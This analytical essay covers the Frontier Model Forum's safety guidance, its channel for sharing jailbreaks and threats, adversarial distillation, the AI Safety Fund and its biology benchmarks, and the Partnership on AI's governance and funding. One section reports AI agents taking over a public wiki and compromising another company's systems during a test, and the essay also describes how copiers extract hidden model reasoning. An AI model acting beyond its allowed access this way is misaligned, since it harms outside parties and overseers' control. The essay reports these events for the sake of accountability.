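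The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) connects agents to the biosafety work. An agent and a specialised biological tool may each look safe alone but together make misuse easier. A developer that tests its model in isolation could miss this danger, which complicates the 2025 threshold. The Forum had already acknowledged a similar weakness in bottleneck assessments, which usually examine one model at a time.

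### Does the guidance ask for anything new?

A group that publishes only what its members can agree on may end up describing what they already do. The Forum presents most of its reports as surveys of current and emerging practice, which largely supports this criticism.

A footnote in the brief on reporting shows how the need for consensus can weaken a recommendation. Testers often give a model extra tools or training to find out the worst it could do. Many experts wanted developers to describe these enhancements publicly, but the Frontier Model Forum found "not sufficient consensus" and kept the details within trusted networks. Publishing them could help an attacker use the same enhancements. But without the details, the public cannot easily tell whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability or because the testers made too little effort. The Forum did accept that developers might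 publish a rough measure of that effort, such as hours spent.

In other passages, the Forum does ask for more. Its cyber report points out that frameworks generally lack thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm. The report also tells companies to write attack scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness and the technique, and to keep them up to date. It says that "several firms" had made such analysis part of their risk management, which suggests that others would have to change. The brief on reporting is similarly specific about what developers should publish. The Forum does not identify which members fell short in either case, so outsiders cannot tell how much it was asking of each.

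The Frontier Model Forum's recommendations sometimes differ from descriptions of company practice by only one word. Its cyber report has a PDF and a web version, neither of which is binding. In the PDF, the Forum writes that companies "should articulate clear kill chains", meaning the steps of an attack, while in the web version it writes that they "often" do.

A record of existing practice can still make developers safer. It makes a safeguard easier to adopt for a company that would otherwise have to work out the method alone. It also lets outsiders compare the members' promises, as the biosafety brief does by printing their thresholds side by side. That format made it easy to see that Google DeepMind's entry had no baseline. By December 2025, according to METR, the company's framework measured added harm against a world without generative AI, though nothing shows that the brief prompted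 the change.

The guidance has also reached people who work on formal standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which makes recommendations for future risk management standards, cites the Forum when it explains what a frontier AI framework does. The six companies' practices therefore have influence beyond their own laboratories, but standards writers who build on them will have to supply the numbers the companies left out.

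## How rival developers share threats and weaknesses

Some safety information is dangerous to publish but useful to a competitor. If a developer discovers a prompt that makes its model explain how to grow a pathogen, publishing the prompt would help attackers. But other developers need it to test their own models for the same weakness. Since March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum has run a private channel for sharing this kind of information.

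### The agreement of March 2025

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts and lawyers. It had also practised on published material, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published threat reports.

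The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities:** weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, or data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data.
- **Threats:** attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who may be behind them and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

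A member that finds a new jailbreak decides for itself whether to share it, and can send the harmful prompts as well as a description. Only Forum members receive the material, and the Forum tries to reach the teams that build defences against that type of problem. Those teams can then test the prompts on their own models.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all limited to safety and security. For example, a recipient may use a jailbreak to write new safety tests, improve its detection of misuse, or train its model to refuse similar prompts. By implication, a recipient may not use a warning about a rival's powerful new model to plan its own product launch.

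The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but not its text or the protocols behind it. The table shows what outsiders can and cannot learn about each step.

| Step | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| A company submits information | The three categories; sharing is voluntary | Any deadlines, the detail expected, whether the sender can stay anonymous |
| Others receive it | Only Forum members take part | Whether every warning goes to all six |
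| Recipients keep it confidential | Legal and technical protections exist | What the protections are and how long they last |
| Recipients use it | The nine permitted uses | Who checks, and what happens after a breach |

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since describing the channel's security would help anyone trying to break into it. But the Forum could publish its deadlines and penalties, if it has any, without that risk. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has been more open. In January 2025, it released a playbook for companies that voluntarily share information about AI security incidents, covering the protections they receive and what the agency does with the information (CISA, 2025).

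### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives the fullest public account of the channel's first year. It reports that members shared information from the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They also used the channel to work on dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. This work produced guidance on how models should answer such prompts, along with datasets for testing them.

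The Forum did not say how many warnings its members had exchanged, which companies had sent them or how quickly they arrived. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but did not say what the improvements were. This description could cover anything from one warning a year between two companies to one a day among six. The Forum had listed no further progress update by 10 September 2026.

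These numbers matter because the channel has its own free-rider problem. A company can read every warning and send none, avoiding the work of writing them up and the embarrassment of admitting a weakness. The Forum could publish the total number of warnings, the typical delay and the share that led to a fix without revealing any jailbreak. It may keep such figures privately, and members can presumably see who contributes. Ferreira reported that the Forum proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in November, which may soon make it easier for members to decide which ones deserve a warning.

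### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it. One is incident response, which aims to contain damage in real time. Suppose a criminal uses a new jailbreak to make company A's model write software that locks a hospital out of its patient records. When A's staff notice, they suspend the criminal's account, block the jailbreak and help the hospital remove the software.

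If the attack is legally a reportable incident, A must also notify a government authority by a deadline. This is called incident reporting. The information goes only from the company to the authority, which uses it for oversight.

On Tuesday, A sends the jailbreak to other developers so that they can test their own models. This is information sharing, which is usually voluntary, and any developer can send or receive it. It works best before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the criminal had tried the same jailbreak on company B's model a week earlier, and B's filters had stopped it. B would have had no damage to contain and probably no obligation to report the attempt, so a voluntary warning from B would have been A's best chance of blocking the jailbreak in time.

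Because of this distinction, the Forum wants laws to define reportable incidents narrowly, so that trivial reports don't bury serious ones, and to give companies enough time to find out what happened. It also warns that companies will share less if a confidential warning to a rival can trigger a duty to report to a regulator.

The last point is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions. If reporting near misses is voluntary, a developer also has some freedom to classify an embarrassing event as only a near miss.

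### Chinese developers and distillation

The channel is best known for its use against distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the US Senate. Developers often distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions.

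Distillation is adversarial when an outsider does it covertly or against the developer's terms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) describes the main methods. A model's written reasoning is especially valuable to copiers, so developers usually hide the full version from users, and copiers try to extract it. Copiers can also have the model correct another model's reasoning or explain how it grades answers. Copying is hard to detect because legitimate users make similar requests.

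On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from a Washington think tank that supports the effort, says the companies announced this. But Bloomberg attributed the information to unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the Forum's news list has no announcement from that month.

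Sharing helps because a copier can spread its requests across several developers. If each company investigated only groups of accounts that sent more than 10,000 suspicious requests a day, a copier could send 8,000 a day to each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without being investigated. If the companies combined their records and could tell that the accounts were connected, they would see 24,000 requests a day, which is over the limit.

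US security agencies later endorsed this approach. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American models through millions of requests. The agencies say the companies spread their activity to avoid detection, and recommend comparing records across developers, cloud platforms and resellers. The listed targets include Grok, whose developer, xAI, is not a Forum member, so a channel limited to members would miss part of such a campaign. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers.

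Copying raises security concerns because it can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told Congress that hackers linked to foreign states could use the copied abilities against the United States. If the copier also releases its model openly, criminals can use it without any safeguards. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, adds that some copied models could have military uses, and argues that companies' own defences are necessary but not enough.

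Critics can reply that the companies are protecting their sales. Toner testified that people largely accept researchers' use of distillation as long as they are not building a commercial competitor. That limit is based on competition rather than the danger the Forum cites. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson who called distillation a common practice, including among American companies, and accused Washington of suppressing competition. The ministry is defending its own country's industry, and the article appeared in a state newspaper.

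The American agencies' evidence gives both sides some support. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied abilities in legal work and creative writing, and that Alibaba copied customer service dialogue, none of which has much to do with weapons. But they also list software engineering and the ability to act as an agent, which could make cyberattacks easier. If a Chinese company copied Claude and added excellent safeguards, much of the Forum's safety argument would no longer apply, but Anthropic would still lose customers. The companies probably have both safety and commercial motives, and outsiders cannot check whether members use the shared information only for security, as the agreement requires.

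The commercial motive also makes this kind of sharing easier to sustain, because each company gains directly from catching a copier and the warning embarrasses only the copier. A company gains less from warning others about its own mistakes, and it risks more by doing so.

### When the failure is the developer's own

In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had taken it over in May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

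OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed. It also said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and promised a framework within weeks.

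OpenAI's point about standards is partly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki incident fits neither category well. But the lack of a standard did not prevent OpenAI from disclosing the incident voluntarily.

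The Forum's agreement could have covered the incident, since "model autonomy" is among its capabilities of concern. OpenAI may have warned the other members, but the confidentiality rules would keep outsiders from knowing. Such a warning would have helped other developers while leaving the public and the wiki's owners uninformed. If OpenAI told no one, it broke no known rule of the agreement, which is voluntary.

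Timing could have mattered too. In July, OpenAI's models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. An early warning about the wiki might have led other developers to look for similar behaviour in their own agents. It is unclear how early a warning could have come because OpenAI has not published when it first learned of the wiki incident, as The Next Web pointed out in a separate article. The Next Web also called detection by outside researchers fragile, since it depends on agents leaving traces in public and on someone looking for them. The late disclosure shows that a voluntary channel can exist for more than a year without ensuring that the public hears about such an incident promptly, though one case cannot show how often developers stay silent.

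### What cybersecurity and aviation do differently

Cybersecurity has long had information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Each typically gathers warnings from organisations in a single sector, such as health care or energy, analyses them and alerts the rest. Its members are mostly potential victims of the same attackers, so they have an obvious reason to help each other. The Forum's channel instead connects the six companies that make the models, and does not include organisations that use them, such as hospitals.

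The US government has planned an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, which would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would probably help developers exchange warnings and brief the government, which could then alert businesses. In February 2026 a CISA official said there was no timeline for creating it.

Aviation does more to encourage people to admit mistakes. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff report errors and near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a database. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify, and investigators handle them separately.

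The biggest difference is that individuals can report without their employer's permission. With a similar system for AI, an OpenAI employee who knew about the wiki could have reported it directly to a neutral body. NASA also neither regulates the airlines nor competes with them, and it makes the lessons available to everyone. But the system would be hard to copy without regulation, because pilots report partly to avoid penalties, and a developer that faces no penalty gains nothing from a waiver.

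A proposal from August 2026 borrows some of these features. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a Shared AI Findings Exchange planned by an alliance of more than 120 technology organisations. It would accept confidential reports of incidents and near misses, notify affected organisations promptly and publish reusable tests and guidance. No single company could control its findings. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because companies rarely publish cases in which an agent tested a boundary and failed to cross it. However, the exchange would rely on organisations volunteering their failures, and its backers were still inviting others to help write the rules.

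### What the Forum asks of government

In June, Meserole asked policymakers to build on existing channels, arguing that trusted relationships would work faster than new institutions. He wanted legal guidance on distillation in particular, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. Finally, he asked that channels focus on information recipients can act on, instead of collecting as much as possible.

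Another part of his testimony weakens the case for relying on existing channels. Meserole said that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks had grown along a predictable trend for nearly two years, yet policymakers knew little about it. By then the Forum was publishing some information about capabilities and risks on its website, and its private channel for members had been running for more than a year. Better briefings through existing channels might solve this, as Meserole hopes, but the channels alone had not kept policymakers informed.

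In July the government created a new channel anyway, a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group has a broader membership than the Forum's channel because it includes developers of open models. But it deals only with flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and energy networks use, so it would not cover a jailbreak that produces advice on biological weapons.

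Legal protection is less secure. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and shields them from some lawsuits for doing so, but it is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that a separate government forum for infrastructure companies has already lost its liability protections. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, said industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about their weaknesses.

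## The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund (AISF), set up in October 2023, pays outside researchers to look for dangers in frontier models that have not yet been found, mostly by designing tests of what the models can do. Its money came from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

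Donors pledged more than $10 million to the fund in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum puts the fund at $12 million in its annual report, but its *AI Safety Fund* page still gave the size as "$10 million+" in August 2026. The higher figure may include later gifts, since the launch notice, which Granted AI has reposted, described the first pledges as an "initial funding commitment", or it may be a more exact version of the old one. The Forum gives no breakdown by donor in the report or on the page. Even if the four companies had supplied the whole $12 million, they would have paid an average of $3 million each.

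### From call to grant

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, was initially the fund's independent administrator. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the institute invited researchers to take part in the first round. It held open competitions for the second.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | By invitation | Open calls, over 100 proposals |
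| Subjects | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive behaviour by AI | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents, synthetic content |
| Awards announced by the Forum | April 2024 | December 2025 |
| Total | $4 million | More than $5.2 million |
| Recipients | 12 | 11 |
| Average grant | About $333,000 | About $473,000 |

The second round began in November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) asked for ways to measure whether a model could help someone evade controls on dangerous biology, and to remove hazardous knowledge from models. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. A separate *RFP* (2024) on AI agents had a limit of $500,000 and also covered authenticating AI-generated media, although none of the titles of the 11 winning projects mentions that subject.

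Universities, non-profits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply. The fund judged proposals on eight criteria, including impact, feasibility, the team's record and plans for outside review. It published no weights for them and did not name its evaluators. The launch notice had promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives, and the Forum mentioned an advisory committee in April 2024. Its announcement of the second round did not name any advisers.

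The fund's calls for proposals closed in January 2025, but it did not award the grants until November. By then, the models that applicants had planned to study were no longer the newest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists some projects whose findings could embarrass the fund's donors. For example, Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and the University of Illinois is measuring the cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer.

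In both calls, the fund said it was independent of its donors and promised that applicants could criticise them and still win money. It also expected grantees to publish openly unless they could show that full access would cause harm. The fund did not say in either call whether donors could read proposals or see results early. It paid only for research on deployed models, so grantees could not use its money to study a model before release, when a bad result could still change the developer's decision.

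The two rounds total $9.2 million, but Meserole wrote in his annual report letter that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million through the fund. He may have been quoting the fund's size, since the Forum had described it 11 days earlier as having "over $10 million in funding." Or his figure may include administration costs or grants the Forum made directly. The Forum has not published accounts that would explain the difference.

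### The Forum takes over

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund itself. The AI Safety Fund presented this as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". The same connection creates a conflict of interest, because the Forum's whole board works for companies that make the models under study. Under Meridian, the companies paid for the research but an outside body handled the grants.

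It is unclear how much this affected the second round. Applicants had submitted proposals to Meridian months before it closed, so Meridian may have picked some or all of the winners. The Forum wrote only that the winners came through "a rigorous review process".

A different grant, apparently separate from the AISF, shows more about how the Forum works with researchers. The Forum, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, paid for a trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Shortly before the trial began, the Forum promised in *Latest from the FMF* that an "independent advisory board" would review the results before publication. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Meserole himself had one of the board's ten seats. Sentinel Bio had another, and the board had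 to authorise publication. Employees of all six Forum members helped with the study's design or operations.

Still, the trial had safeguards. The funders could advise on the design but not control it. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI. The companies' involvement probably also made the trial more informative, because participants used models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have tested.

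For AISF grantees, the more likely danger is self-censorship. A researcher with a one-year grant will soon need another and may hesitate to publish damaging results about a company that helps govern the next funder. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The Forum's leverage is limited, because at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains after the two rounds. The Forum could further reduce the risk by naming its reviewers, barring company staff from decisions about studies of their own products, and guaranteeing grantees the right to publish after a security review.

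### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the non-profit SecureBio completed in early 2025. It has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, with original photographs and microscope images. Experts wrote and checked the questions to test practical knowledge, such as how to work out why an experiment has failed. This knowledge is harder to find in a textbook than general facts about viruses.

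Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones. For example, if the first and third of five statements are correct, someone who selects the first, third and fourth gets no credit. A random guess on such a question would succeed about once in 32 attempts.

This helps explain why even specialists did badly. *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, although they could use the internet and answered questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

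That result does not mean a beginner with o3 could do a virologist's job. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing tests miss important physical obstacles to making a weapon, and that measuring them probably requires studies of people in laboratories. The Forum's trial was such a study. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Half could use leading models, which the researchers had chosen partly for their VCT scores. The others had the internet but no AI.

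Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the background to ask the right questions or notice wrong answers, whereas experts write the questions in tests like the VCT.

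The trial offers limited reassurance, however. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but there were only nine successes in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

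AI's benefit to novices is much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on a set of biology tests that included the VCT. Access to AI raised their overall accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and often brought them close to or above the experts' level. A VCT score is therefore good evidence of a model's knowledge, but weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the model in a laboratory.

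Once models beat most experts, a test like this also becomes less useful as a warning, because a further rise in the score is weak evidence that the danger has grown. SecureBio has since built ABC-Bench, a test of what AI agents can do. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models consistently matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures, but their results were more mixed on tasks that needed creativity. SecureBio's second AISF grant was for tests of this general kind, though it is not clear that the grant paid for ABC-Bench.

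### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

Nemesys Insights, a research company, used its AISF grant to build a test that follows the stages of a biological attack. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier tests for using long lists of unconnected questions, not distinguishing a small terrorist cell from a state weapons programme, and leaving out practical matters such as avoiding detection.

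The team asked ten biosecurity experts to divide an attack into 9 categories, 27 smaller elements and 117 tasks. Seven experts and eight people without technical training in biology then wrote 2,991 questions that an attacker might ask. The team included the non-experts to imitate less skilled attackers, who may gain the most from AI. It then removed duplicates, general questions about terrorism and questions an ordinary search could easily answer, which left 1,361.

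*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team next turned these into prompts for a model. They gathered more than 7,000 candidates from prompt writers, red-team exercises and existing tests, and kept 1,010 after checking that each could show whether a model gives help beyond what other sources provide.

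The structure matters because a total score may not show where a model is dangerous. Suppose two models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. The first gets half of the questions right at every stage of an attack. The second answers every question about choosing a target correctly, but none about producing the bacteria. A developer would need different safeguards for each model, and a group that already had the bacteria would gain more from the second.

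In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the benchmark on one frontier model and had people judge the answers. They concluded that it was a viable way to assess risk quickly. However, they were evaluating their own product, and a pilot with a single model cannot show how well the benchmark distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones.

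The Forum said in June 2025 that the benchmark was complete but would not be published until the hazards had been reviewed. The three papers appeared on 9 December. They explain the method, but the team restricts the full list of tasks to vetted users because the list could help someone plan an attack. In its annual report, the Forum still described the dataset as forthcoming, and it had not listed a release on its news page by September 2026.

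This caution is sensible, but it may limit the benchmark's use. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which presents a competing framework, praises the benchmark as an important step towards realistic threat scenarios but criticises it for lacking an explicit scale for how serious an answer is. For its own comparison, the paper used WMDP, an older public test, as the most standard reference point.

### What the money added

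The AISF is small even by the standards of AI safety grants. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, awarded £27 million (about $36 million) to 60 projects in its first round, three times the AISF's total size (Cummings, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, 2026). OpenAI alone contributed $7.5 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also supported the project. The AISF's $9.2 million over roughly two years is closer to what the Foresight Institute, a non-profit, awards, which is $4.5–5.5 million a year (Foresight Institute, *Guidelines and Policies*, 2025).

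The Alignment Project also shows that companies can pool money without managing it. Government funders can be closely involved too. The AI Security Institute helps shortlisted applicants refine their proposals and holds regular progress meetings with grantees, but it does not sell the models that the researchers study.

Some AISF projects would probably have found money elsewhere. Apollo Research and FAR.AI, another grantee, are established safety organisations, and Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* invited applications for technical AI safety research in 2025. The case for the AISF is stronger for the two biology benchmarks. They needed many hours of scarce expert time, produced data that nobody could safely sell on an open market, and were useful to every major developer. One company could have paid for such a test alone, but its rivals would have had less reason to trust or use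 it. Sharing the cost made a common test easier to produce. A philanthropic or government funder could also have funded a common test, so the AISF may only have made these tests happen sooner.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. If the full $2.8 million is available, it would pay for about six more grants of the second round's average size. By September 2026 the Forum had listed no new awards.

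## How the Partnership on AI is governed and who has left it

The Partnership on AI, which is seven years older than the Frontier Model Forum, gives outsiders half the seats on its board, while the Forum gives them none. The Partnership's members include persistent critics of the technology industry, such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the AI Now Institute. Some other critics have left, and their reasons help show how much influence membership gives civil society over companies.

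### The founders' promise

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on 28 September 2016. In their press release, which appears in AmCham Norway's *Industry Leaders Establish Partnership on AI Best Practices*, they said it would conduct research, publish it under an open licence and recommend best practices. Its subjects would range from fairness and privacy to the reliability of AI systems. The founders promised money and research help, and said the organisation did not intend to lobby. They also promised equal board representation for corporate and non-corporate members. The press release does not mention any way to enforce the best practices.

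The founders gave both public-spirited and commercial reasons for creating the Partnership. Suleyman (2016), writing on behalf of DeepMind in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, said that AI's benefits depended on public engagement and ethical discussion as well as on algorithms and data. He hoped for new forms of collaboration and accountability. Fortune (2016) quoted Ralf Herbrich of Amazon as wanting the Partnership to "improve customer trust and benefit society". The commercial motive makes critics suspect that the Partnership is reputational cover, though a company can want public trust and also intend to earn it.

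At first, only company representatives led the organisation. Conn (2016) lists Suleyman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as co-chairs, alongside representatives of Amazon, Facebook, Google and IBM. In January 2017 Apple joined, and the Partnership appointed six independent directors to balance the six from companies. All twelve had equal voting rights, according to the announcement quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017). The independent directors came from the ACLU, the MacArthur Foundation, the University of California, Berkeley, the Peterson Institute, a scientific society for AI researchers, and OpenAI.

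OpenAI's place on the non-profit side of the board now looks odd. It was a non-profit laboratory at the time, and its director on the board was Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Within a few years, OpenAI had become one of the companies whose conduct the Partnership was trying to improve. The balance between non-profits and companies on the board therefore depends on keeping each member's classification up to date.

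### Who can join and what they promise

By May 2026 the Partnership had 145 partners in 19 countries, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide it produced. The Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists about 140 partners, roughly 25 of them businesses. These include AI developers, but also Mastercard, JPMorganChase and IKEA's largest retailer. Most of the others are universities, charities, foundations and media organisations, but they also include three United Nations agencies and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, only Anthropic is not on the list.

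An organisation can apply to join the Partnership on AI at any time. Each company that joins makes an annual charitable contribution, but the Partnership gives no amount on its governance page. Non-profit partners pay nothing, according to *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of the Partnership's work on AI-generated media.

Partners also promise very little. When it admitted the Chinese company Baidu in 2018, the Partnership on AI said that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" a set of tenets, which include being accountable to a broad range of people and protecting privacy. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership lists no safety requirements for applicants on its governance page. This suits an organisation that wants to include companies such as IKEA's retailer, but it means that membership tells outsiders little about how a partner behaves.

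### Who decides

Google and DeepMind share one of the companies' seats on the board, taking turns each year. Businesses make up only about a sixth of the partners, so equal representation on the board gives them far more weight than their numbers would. If the board decides by simple majority, company and civil society directors can each block a proposal, but neither group can pass one without at least one vote from the other.

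Directors approve the overall strategy and leave the content of individual projects to others. The Partnership says this rule is meant to stop them from dictating research results. It prevents a company's director from removing an awkward finding, but also a human rights group's director from inserting a demand.

Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), which covers 2024, lists each director as working only one hour a week, the same as the Forum's company directors in its first year. One of the Partnership's directors was Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, who also represents the company on the Forum's board. The Partnership had 28 employees in 2024, so its staff probably have most of the influence over the text of its guidance.

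When three directors finished their terms, the Partnership on AI appointed Helen King of Google DeepMind, Roslyn Docktor of IBM and Christina Colclough, a campaigner for workers' rights. Docktor runs IBM's technology policy worldwide. She joined when Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who had been a director since the Partnership was founded, stepped down.

In March 2026 Jatin Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, replaced Jerremy Holland of Apple as chair of the board. All previous chairs had come from large technology companies. The Partnership on AI also named two vice-chairs, Prem Natarajan of the bank Capital One and Nicol Turner Lee, who founded the AI Equity Lab. Aythora can influence strategy, but the rule on individual projects limits what any chair can do about a particular guideline.

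In 2025 the Partnership created the SAIGE Council, a standing group of researchers who advise on the independence and rigour of its work, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It also launched a European Steering Committee, its first regional body. At the time, 25 of its 140 partners had headquarters in the EU or the UK. The committee advises on strategy, programmes and partnerships, and its subjects include the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, auditing, AI agents and chatbots that act as companions.

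Seven of the committee's original 18 members work for large businesses, including Amazon, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others come from research and campaigning organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Peter Van Dyck, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, told the Partnership on AI that membership offered a "seat at the table" where AI norms take shape, and he called this critical for advising clients. A business can gain from belonging without changing how it uses AI.

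### Who pays

The founding companies started the Partnership with multi-year grants. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* gives the totals from the Partnership's tax returns, shown here in millions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
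| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The Partnership spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, and used up $7.3 million, more than half of its reserves. It returned to a surplus in 2024. Its 2024 revenue was about three times the Forum's FY2025 revenue.

In 2025, companies supplied 53% of revenue and philanthropy 47%. The Partnership did not give the total in its annual report. If total revenue was close to the $9 million of 2024, companies gave about $4.8 million, an average of roughly $190,000 for each business on the partner list. The largest companies may well give much more.

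The tax return is a better measure of how much the Partnership depends on large donors. The Partnership received $33.3 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024, including at least $15 million from donors who each gave more than about $700,000 over the five years. These donors could be companies, foundations or both.

Companies cannot earmark their main contributions for particular projects, so they cannot directly pay for a favourable paper. But they can stop giving, and losing a large corporate donor would affect the Partnership much more than losing a charity that pays nothing. This gives the companies informal influence that equal voting rights do not remove.

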